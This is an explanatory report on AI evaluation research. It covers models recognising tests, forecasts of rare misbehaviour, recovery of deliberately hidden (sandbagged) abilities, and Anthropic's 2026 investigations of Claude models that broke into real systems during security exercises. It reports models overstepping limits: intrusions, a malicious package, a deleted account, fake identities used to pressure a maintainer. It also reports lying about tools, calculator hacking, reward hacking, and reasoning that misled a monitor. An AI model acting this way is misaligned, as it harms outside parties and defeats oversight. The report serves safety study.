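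As the first two rows show, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked to, but in at least 73% of alignment-test samples it did not write that it was in one. This gap matters for any claim about what a model "knew", because identifying a test afterwards does not show that the model acted on that thought at the time. The copy doing the sorting could also see the whole transcript, and it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named as a solution. The real conversations it mislabelled were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

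Real tasks can also look like tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) deals with this by using records of staff at Britain's AI Security Institute working with Claude Code, and separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a task makes the model suspicious in real use too, removing that suspicion from the test would make the test less realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, makes a similar comparison and reports that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. The exception was a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. Beam sometimes remarked on the attempt, which its developer thinks may be a good habit.

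### How well the predicted rates matched real ones

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations. The researchers revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. Five of the results, per 100,000 responses, show how uneven the accuracy was:

| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
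|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Writing that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong about both the direction and the size of the change.

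Across three releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast that put common behaviours above rare ones would correlate well with the real rates, because they range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000.

The comparison with OpenAI's hard-prompt tests is also less secure than it first appeared. With the forecasts frozen, the simulation did better by a margin that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The researchers then found a mistake in their calculation of the hard-prompt estimates, and correcting it raised that probability to 4.7%. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they advise against treating the result as confirmation.

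### Why the calculator forecast was 21 times too low

By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had a name and a grader for calculator hacking and was testing on real conversations, yet the simulation still greatly underestimated how often it occurred. This looks like an elicitation failure, since a coverage gap can't explain it. The term "elicitation failure" covers at least three problems, each with its own check.

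| What went wrong | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had an ability that testers did not bring out | Better tools, more effort or light retraining | The ability appears, but not when a model known to lack it gets the same treatment |
| The model recognised the test and acted differently | The same task in a more realistic form | The behaviour becomes more common as the signs of a test disappear |
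| Testers drew too few samples | Many more samples from the same test | The behaviour appears at a low rate with nothing else changed |

GPT-5.4 was plainly able to produce the behaviour, since it did so a few times in the simulation. Too few samples can't explain the miss either. At the real rate, even 50,000 replies should contain about 18 cases, and the chance of seeing no more than one is less than one in a million.

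Test recognition also explains the difference poorly. Even if GPT-5.4 never used the trick in replays it recognised, a 21-fold drop in the rate would require it to have recognised about 95% of the replays in which it would otherwise have used the trick. GPT-5.2 took only 5.1% of replays for tests. GPT-5.4 seldom wrote that it was being tested, and did so about as often in the simulation as in real use. It could have recognised replays without writing so, but the results contain no evidence of this.

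The remaining explanation, which Williams and colleagues favour, is that the software that generated the test replies caused the miss. If they are right, the miss was a system change, because users met a different set-up from the one tested. OpenAI says it has since fixed the mismatch, but the paper does not report a new calculator forecast with the corrected software, which would be the obvious way to confirm the diagnosis.

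The OpenAI card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, still called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates.

### Making a test more realistic

Tools are the hardest part of a conversation to replay. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' outputs. In a first attempt, a judge shown one real and one simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to some services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

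Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which were collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to publication. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using them to choose the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to OpenAI, the forecasts are weakest where use has changed most since the conversations were collected, especially in technical work and work by agents.

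A developer can also look for unknown faults after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find them from users' responses. This should work well for flattery or forgotten instructions. It would probably have worked less well for calculator hacking, since users who get a correct answer have little reason to complain.

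### Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

When a model fails a test, the testers usually can't know whether it lacks the ability or just didn't show it. To study this, researchers deliberately hide an ability by training a "password-locked" model, which performs well when the prompt contains a certain phrase and poorly otherwise. Because they know how well the model can perform, they can measure how much of the ability each method of drawing it out recovers.

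*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested making small random changes to a model's parameters, which takes little compute. The changes raised a locked model's accuracy in all five repeats. They produced no detectable improvement when the same model was given the password, as one would expect if they disrupted the lock and did not add knowledge.

Later results for noise are less encouraging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on four models. Two were password-locked, and two were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted their internal processing. The table gives accuracy after each recovery attempt.

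| | Password lock, base model | Password lock, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Light retraining | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Full retraining | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| The paper's own method | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Every established method in the table missed much of the ability in at least one model. Putting five examples in the prompt worked best on the password-locked models, where retraining did badly, but on the circuit-broken base model it recovered less than half as much as retraining did. Retraining was also erratic. On the password-locked base model, full retraining averaged 28% over five trials with a spread of 17 points, so a single trial could have misled a tester.

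Methods that act on selected parts of the model look more dependable. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovering 90% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven locked models, about as much as retraining did. Random changes of the same kind recovered nothing, which is good evidence that the method found an ability rather than created one. On models that another group had locked, the method recovered 99% and 94% in two versions of Mistral, but only 44% in Gemma, a Google model.

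These experiments suggest that if an ability appears in a model after light retraining, and the same retraining does not produce it in a model known to lack it, the first test failed to bring it out. If the ability does not appear, the model may still have it, because the testers may just have picked the wrong method.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) warns that the strong behaviour of a deliberately locked model may be unusually accessible, so retraining could work better on such a model than on one whose ability is hidden naturally. Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only reward an ability that the model shows at least occasionally.

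### Forecasting behaviours too rare to appear in a test

If testers may have drawn too few samples, a developer can check by drawing more, but it can't practically run as many prompts as users will send. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use far fewer prompts and extrapolate from the riskiest ones.

In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, the tenth worst produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts and the worst once in 1,000. As powers of ten, these odds are one in 10⁴ and one in 10³. Going from the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1% therefore cuts the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts cuts it by the same proportion. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an exponent of about 2.25, or one dangerous answer in 180 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7, or one in 50.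 A test that asked each of the original 1,000 prompts once would very probably have produced no dangerous answers.

Because the real forecasts rest on only ten prompts, a few unusual ones can distort them. When the researchers forecast the most dangerous prompt in a large set, 72% of the results fell within a factor of ten of the truth, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The method underestimated the danger, which is the worse error in a safety test, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the prompts.

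Estimating a probability of one in 1,000 by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so for most of their experiments Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. This method is quick but misses other wordings of the same harmful content.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the problem with a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each prompt. It used 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. Estimates from 30% of the prompts reliably forecast results for the other 70%. This is an easier task than the earlier paper's, which forecast for up to 900 times as many prompts as it had tested. It would be even easier if paraphrases of the same question appeared in both groups.

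Neither method can correct for a model that behaves better under test, because the probabilities would then be too low from the start.

### Experiments that change whether the model recognises a test

To show that recognising a test changed a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that recognition while keeping the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Finding both effects is strong evidence, because damage to the model's reasoning might explain one of them but is unlikely to explain both.

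*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a method that changes the model internally. The researchers first trained a model to write type hints, a kind of label in Python programs, during tests but not in real use. They then added a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which suppressed its recognition that it was being tested and made it write programs as if it were in real use. Because they had trained the difference into the model themselves, they knew how it should behave if the method worked. A developer who applies the method to an ordinary model doesn't know this in advance, and so can't be sure that the behaviour it sees afterwards is what users will get.

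A model can come to recognise tests more often without anyone training it to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests.

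The same research shows why it can be hard to say what the model believed. The model's reasoning used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably and wavered between them. In one test, where the model learned that a high score would stop its release, it reasoned about being tested more often as training went on. This did not happen in a version where a low score would stop the release. How often a model mentions a test therefore depends on the consequences of its score as well as on how artificial the test looks.

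### When "the model knew it was being tested" is justified

The claim is well supported when the same model, given the same task, misbehaves more as signs of a test are removed and less when they are put back. The experiment in which models changed their judgements about war after one added sentence meets half of this standard, because the experimenters only added a sign of a test. A high rate of recognising tests is not enough on its own. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.2 might be more aware of tests than some earlier OpenAI models, yet its rates of deception were generally similar to those of its peers.

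A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. In one test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, 54.9% of samples at a late stage of training contained reasoning about grading or oversight, and the model misbehaved in 95.2%. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Meta's Muse Spark named its testers and called their scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but still took covert actions. A developer who discounts good results because the model recognised the test should not assume that bad results are equally unreliable.

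When a model's written reasoning does not mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that the model did not notice. According to the same post, researchers examining the internals of Claude Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without writing anything about them. In some tests described in a section that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.2 card in April 2026, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not use a hint, yet it was more likely to choose a wrong answer. In the released version of o3, reasoning about oversight in the log test had fallen to 2.7% and misbehaviour to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing about the oversight.

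The explanation that the model knew it was being tested can't be disproved if a mention of testing counts as proof that it knew and the lack of one counts as proof that it hid the knowledge. Pollsters who blamed their errors on shy voters had a similar excuse until somebody checked whether those voters existed. The explanation also spares the developer awkward questions, because it sounds better to say that a clever model recognised a test than to admit that nobody had written the test or that it ran on the wrong software.

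The researchers could reject the model's recognition that it was being tested as the likely cause of the missed calculator hacking because they had measured recognition in the replays and had run GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Without those two measurements, they could easily have blamed test recognition instead of the fault in the software, since calculator hacking is a form of deception, it came from a reasoning model, and a forecast missed it by a factor of 21.

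## Claude's break-ins during security tests in 2026: a first explanation withdrawn

During security exercises in 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems and described them as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first accepted that the models had mistaken the systems for part of the exercise, and mainly blamed the way the exercises had been set up. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation, largely because of experiments on Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models.

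### What the models did

Anthropic uses "capture-the-flag" exercises to measure how good its models are at hacking. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a private network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises in which the break-ins occurred. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, it could reach the internet. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that stop released models from helping with attacks.

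Seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours, ended with Claude inside systems that had nothing to do with the exercise.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Entered one outside party's system and read a person's private information | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company's system and, in the worst run, downloaded user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
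| Internal research model | Entered one outside party's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package and entered a security firm's database | Simulated |

Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from. PyPI removed it within the hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware.

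### The explanation of 30 July

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the three incidents known by then and calls them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a test. This explanation had reasonable support. Anthropic had told Claude something false about the internet. A capture-the-flag exercise instructs the model to attack, and designers often include realistic details, so a target that looked real was not clear evidence that it was. The models kept to their assigned task, and the newest of the three, the internal research model, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company.

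Some of the details already counted against the first explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal regardless of what it had believed.

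Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, but left open how much the models had known. In its full account of 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It blamed the earlier mistake on haste. Anthropic had started looking through its records on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and published its first explanation within a week.

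### The same evidence, with and without its context

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. They showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. It had described 72% of the new evidence as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

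Inability therefore can't explain the mistake. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies didn't have Mythos 5's instructions, which said that everything was a simulation and should have made it harder to convince otherwise. The researchers also asked the copies the question directly, which nobody did with Mythos 5 during its run.

The false instructions excuse Mythos 5's early misreadings much better than its late ones, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose Mythos 5 began by considering a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic output was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten such outputs, if independent, would make the two about equally likely, and twenty would make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely. Mythos 5 received many more than twenty. The outputs weren't fully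 independent, since one very thorough simulation could produce them all, but Mythos 5 never tested systematically whether it was in one.

The internal research model ran such tests and still reached the wrong answer. While deliberating, it counted 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw each piece alone. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

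### Changing the evidence and running the model again

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, stronger signs of reality should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the record, to see whether it acts differently. The researchers chose two points, one when Mythos 5 was only exploring and one when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the latest evidence to look more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

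At the later point, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations, and signs that it was real raised that share to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45%. In one continuation, it wrote that it might be looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

This is the best single piece of evidence against the July explanation, because the model's stated belief changed a great deal while its behaviour hardly changed. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was indifferent to whether the target was real. A model that had come to think there was a one-in-five chance of a real target might write that the target could be real while still thinking a simulation more likely. Continuing at those odds would be reckless, but it wouldn't mean that the model's beliefs had no influence on its behaviour.

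Another version of the experiment supports this milder reading. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, although serious doubt had not stopped it. In 22% of these continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

The researchers also inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were within bounds.

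| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", meaning that a few turns of the model's own activity can outweigh an instruction. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 continuations per row. If that was the sample size, a fall from 90% to 40% would still be very unlikely to happen by chance, but the differences between the later rows would mean little.

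The edit itself may also have contributed. Mythos 5 had taken the intervening turns before anyone added the reminder, so the edited record appeared to show a model that had read the instruction and ignored it. A model that continues such a record may be imitating that apparent disregard. Anthropic acknowledges more generally that a resampled model may misbehave partly because the earlier record already contains misbehaviour. It also notes that edited evidence and simulated tool outputs can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

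Resampling also undermined one of the hopeful points in the July account. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had originally recognised a real company and stopped. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of these continuations, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half the runs would still have been going after about 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, some runs might never have stopped.

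### Asking Mythos 5 what it believed

The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. That figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package after roughly 1,400 actions. Evidence that the internet was real had accumulated throughout, so a model that weighed it fairly should have become more likely to acknowledge the possibility.

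Acknowledgements jumped back to about 40% after the second compaction, when the software replaces a long record with a summary to save space. This fits the idea that the accumulated record influenced the answers, although a summary also leaves out evidence.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and 13% otherwise. It may have been withholding something from the operators, or the word "private" may prompt a confession whether or not there is anything to confess. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew its earlier admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. The answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of the same belief.

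The main weakness of these questions is that their wording affects the answer. Mythos 5 often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a direct question about the internet.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates Mythos 5's internal activity into ordinary language. For 44 of 234 actions where the model had written that the environment was simulated, the tool produced a description suggesting that it was real. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. The 44 cases would be easier to interpret if compared with the rate of such descriptions in runs that really were simulated.

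The comparisons between edited and unedited records deserve more weight than written reasoning and answers to questions, which Anthropic writes that it trusts most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is odd, since written reasoning had misled the company in this inquiry. Anthropic partly supports giving the comparisons more weight when it says that it has most confidence in comparisons between conditions. It used language models to grade most of the results, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort both sides of a comparison in much the same way.

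One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same mistake its staff had in July. It read the record of the Mythos 5 run and flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages and actions, it flagged about 50%.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 had the opposite view of its target from Mythos 5. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, and in 75% that it had permission to enter the system. It thought the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise's network.

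If so, more proof that the company was real should make no difference, and a lack of permission should matter a lot. Resampling confirmed both predictions. Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the company's system in about 69% of unedited continuations and 67% of those in which researchers had added a record showing that the business was years old. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading without changing anything. An explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced the figure to zero.

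Opus 4.7's reasoning rarely addressed whether it had permission. But when the researchers asked who had granted permission, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. A developer who fixed only the tendency to mistake real systems for simulations would not have fixed this failure to consider permission.

### What remains of the operational explanation

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off from the internet. It also accepts that its instructions were poor. They stated that Claude had no internet access but did not tell it to stay off the internet or specify which systems were within bounds. Its new rules require outside testers to include both of these instructions and to confirm that an exercise can be solved.

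The last rule matters because several of the exercises broke down. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. When researchers added an instruction that let the model give up without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. From a later point, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. The operational explanation accounts for much of what these two models did.

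The set-up accounts for much less of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic had Mythos 5 and other Claude models continue from the record of that run, starting where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Mythos 5 declined to go ahead in about 23% of continuations, Opus 4.8 in about 80%, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in all of them. Every model had the same misleading instructions and open internet access, so the set-up can't explain the differences.

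The comparison is limited because each model continued for only one turn, and all but Mythos 5 were continuing another model's work, which they might have been readier to abandon. Opus 5 did much worse when continuing from the internal research model's record, almost never declining. The rates also depend on the grading. From the same point in the same run, Mythos 5 was graded as going ahead in about 77% of continuations in this experiment and as acting outside the exercise in about 45% in the earlier one.

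A separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that this kind of behaviour can occur without a wrongly connected exercise. In July 2026 Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs there.

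AISI's set-up had its own faults. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution, and nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone. But the model also broke the task's limits in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, resampled AISI's most serious run in a similar way. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

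Here even plain statements did not reliably stop Mythos 5, whereas a single line had always stopped its original plan in Anthropic's experiment. The reason may be where the statement appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI's edits were part of a long summary. That would fit the reminder's fading effect, but nobody has tested it by moving the same sentence between the two places.

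Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was itself an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All 15 favoured the conclusion that it was a simulation, whereas carelessness alone should have produced bad arguments for both conclusions. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain them. However, the researchers drew up the list themselves, and may have found it easier to spot bad arguments for a conclusion they knew to be false.

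### Why the tests before release had missed it

Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A new test supports this coverage gap as the reason earlier testing missed the behaviour. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise of this kind, the unchanged Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act in 82% of 150 runs. Because this exercise was also artificial, it is unlikely that earlier tests missed the behaviour because the model recognised them as tests.

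METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested what Mythos 5 could do before its release by giving it 38 difficult software tasks. METR noticed that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, but such tasks would not show how it treats strangers' computers.

Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, so it knew about this type of behaviour but not how serious it could become. In one business test, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical.

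Anthropic had also seen a slight difference between two versions of Mythos 5. In training the first, it had included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting that they were impossible. It left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because it suspected them of making the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than earlier differences between repeated training runs. Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable. The company now says that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual behaviour.

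This partly resembles an overruled warning, although a difference within the normal range of variation is a weak warning. The choice looked safer than it was because the tests did not include the situation in which the two versions might have differed most.

### When the model is right to call a test a simulation

AISI built a similar simulated test with 100 scenarios. AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity.

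| | Anthropic: any severely harmful act | AISI: attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 misbehaved most often in both tests. Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 40% as often as Mythos 5 in one test and 0.5% as often in the other.

Neither test can easily separate a sound inference that the situation is fake from the bias that Mythos 5 showed on the real internet, and Anthropic could not solve this problem. Whenever a model did serious harm in Anthropic's test, it had written that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it thought the computer systems were real but the people were bots or actors. These beliefs were broadly correct. A model that attacks a company it has correctly identified as simulated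 hurts nobody, and a careful person might do the same.

The real incidents are a good reason not to dismiss the test results, because Mythos 5 also excused its behaviour in those incidents by saying it was in a simulation, when it was not. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. A developer could also count how often a model calls its surroundings simulated during harmless work on the real internet. If it often did so, its correct statements in a test would be weak evidence that it had recognised the test.

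Newer models may have done better partly because they recognised what the test was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs. Later Anthropic models raised it far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

None of these figures is an estimate of how often users would encounter the behaviour. Anthropic's test used an automated auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. The 82% applies only to impossible tasks with unclear permission, and Anthropic doesn't know how often those arise in real use. That rate may be too high even for security exercises, since Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its real runs at AISI.

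The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises. In another simulation, Anthropic gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

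### The search for a cause in training

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish how training and the conditions of use produced the motives behind them. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

During the training of Mythos 5, an automated classifier flagged mild forms of this reasoning in 3.4% of episodes at an early stage and 2.0% at a late one. The most common form was to break a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. If training had directly rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more frequent, so Anthropic concluded that its training did not obviously encourage it. In the case of OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, the habit grew during training, and investigators found a reward signal that favoured it.

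In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly while giving the excuse that nothing was real. Most of these episodes were computer tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites in these tasks were simulated. Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

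Even if the rate in training was low and falling, the model could have learned a broader lesson, such as that persistence is rewarded. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking contributed. To test the effects of reward hacking, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the same model before this training misbehaved less. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

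Anthropic came closest to an ablation with the impossible tasks. It took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning, trained it with a wider range of alignment tasks, and compared the result with the finished model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8, over 60 simulated runs each. This is fairly good evidence that such training reduces the fault, but it doesn't show where the fault came from.

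Biased reasoning can't fully explain why Mythos 5 stood out. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, averaging between 4.5 and 5.9, yet they committed far fewer harmful acts in the simulated security exercise. Mythos 5 may have been more reckless, or more able to carry out the actions its biased reasoning had justified.

### A missed incident, and what outsiders have been able to check

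Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and relied on an AI agent to find those with internet access. The agent missed some. In August, staff came across the missed runs while gathering records to share with METR and found the fourth incident, from January, which involved the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

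Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search that caught half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this search already knew what those four looked like.

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described lesser incidents in which models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

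Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. They don't contradict the result of the larger search, which covered only cases as bad as the first four. But in September Anthropic had called the misconduct in the break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. Some of the October cases came from the company's internal use, so Claude evidently can work around limits in milder ways outside hacking exercises.

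Irregular told Axios in July that it was conducting its own investigation. METR agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gave it access to records from before and after the incidents, and to employees who were free to share confidential information. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings.

METR has published other work on Anthropic this autumn, under tighter conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it asked for no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

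Anthropic has released the record of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of the model's written reasoning. Repeating the resampling would require Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have stopped each of the first three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model did anything that needed explaining.

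## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: what an outside investigator could establish

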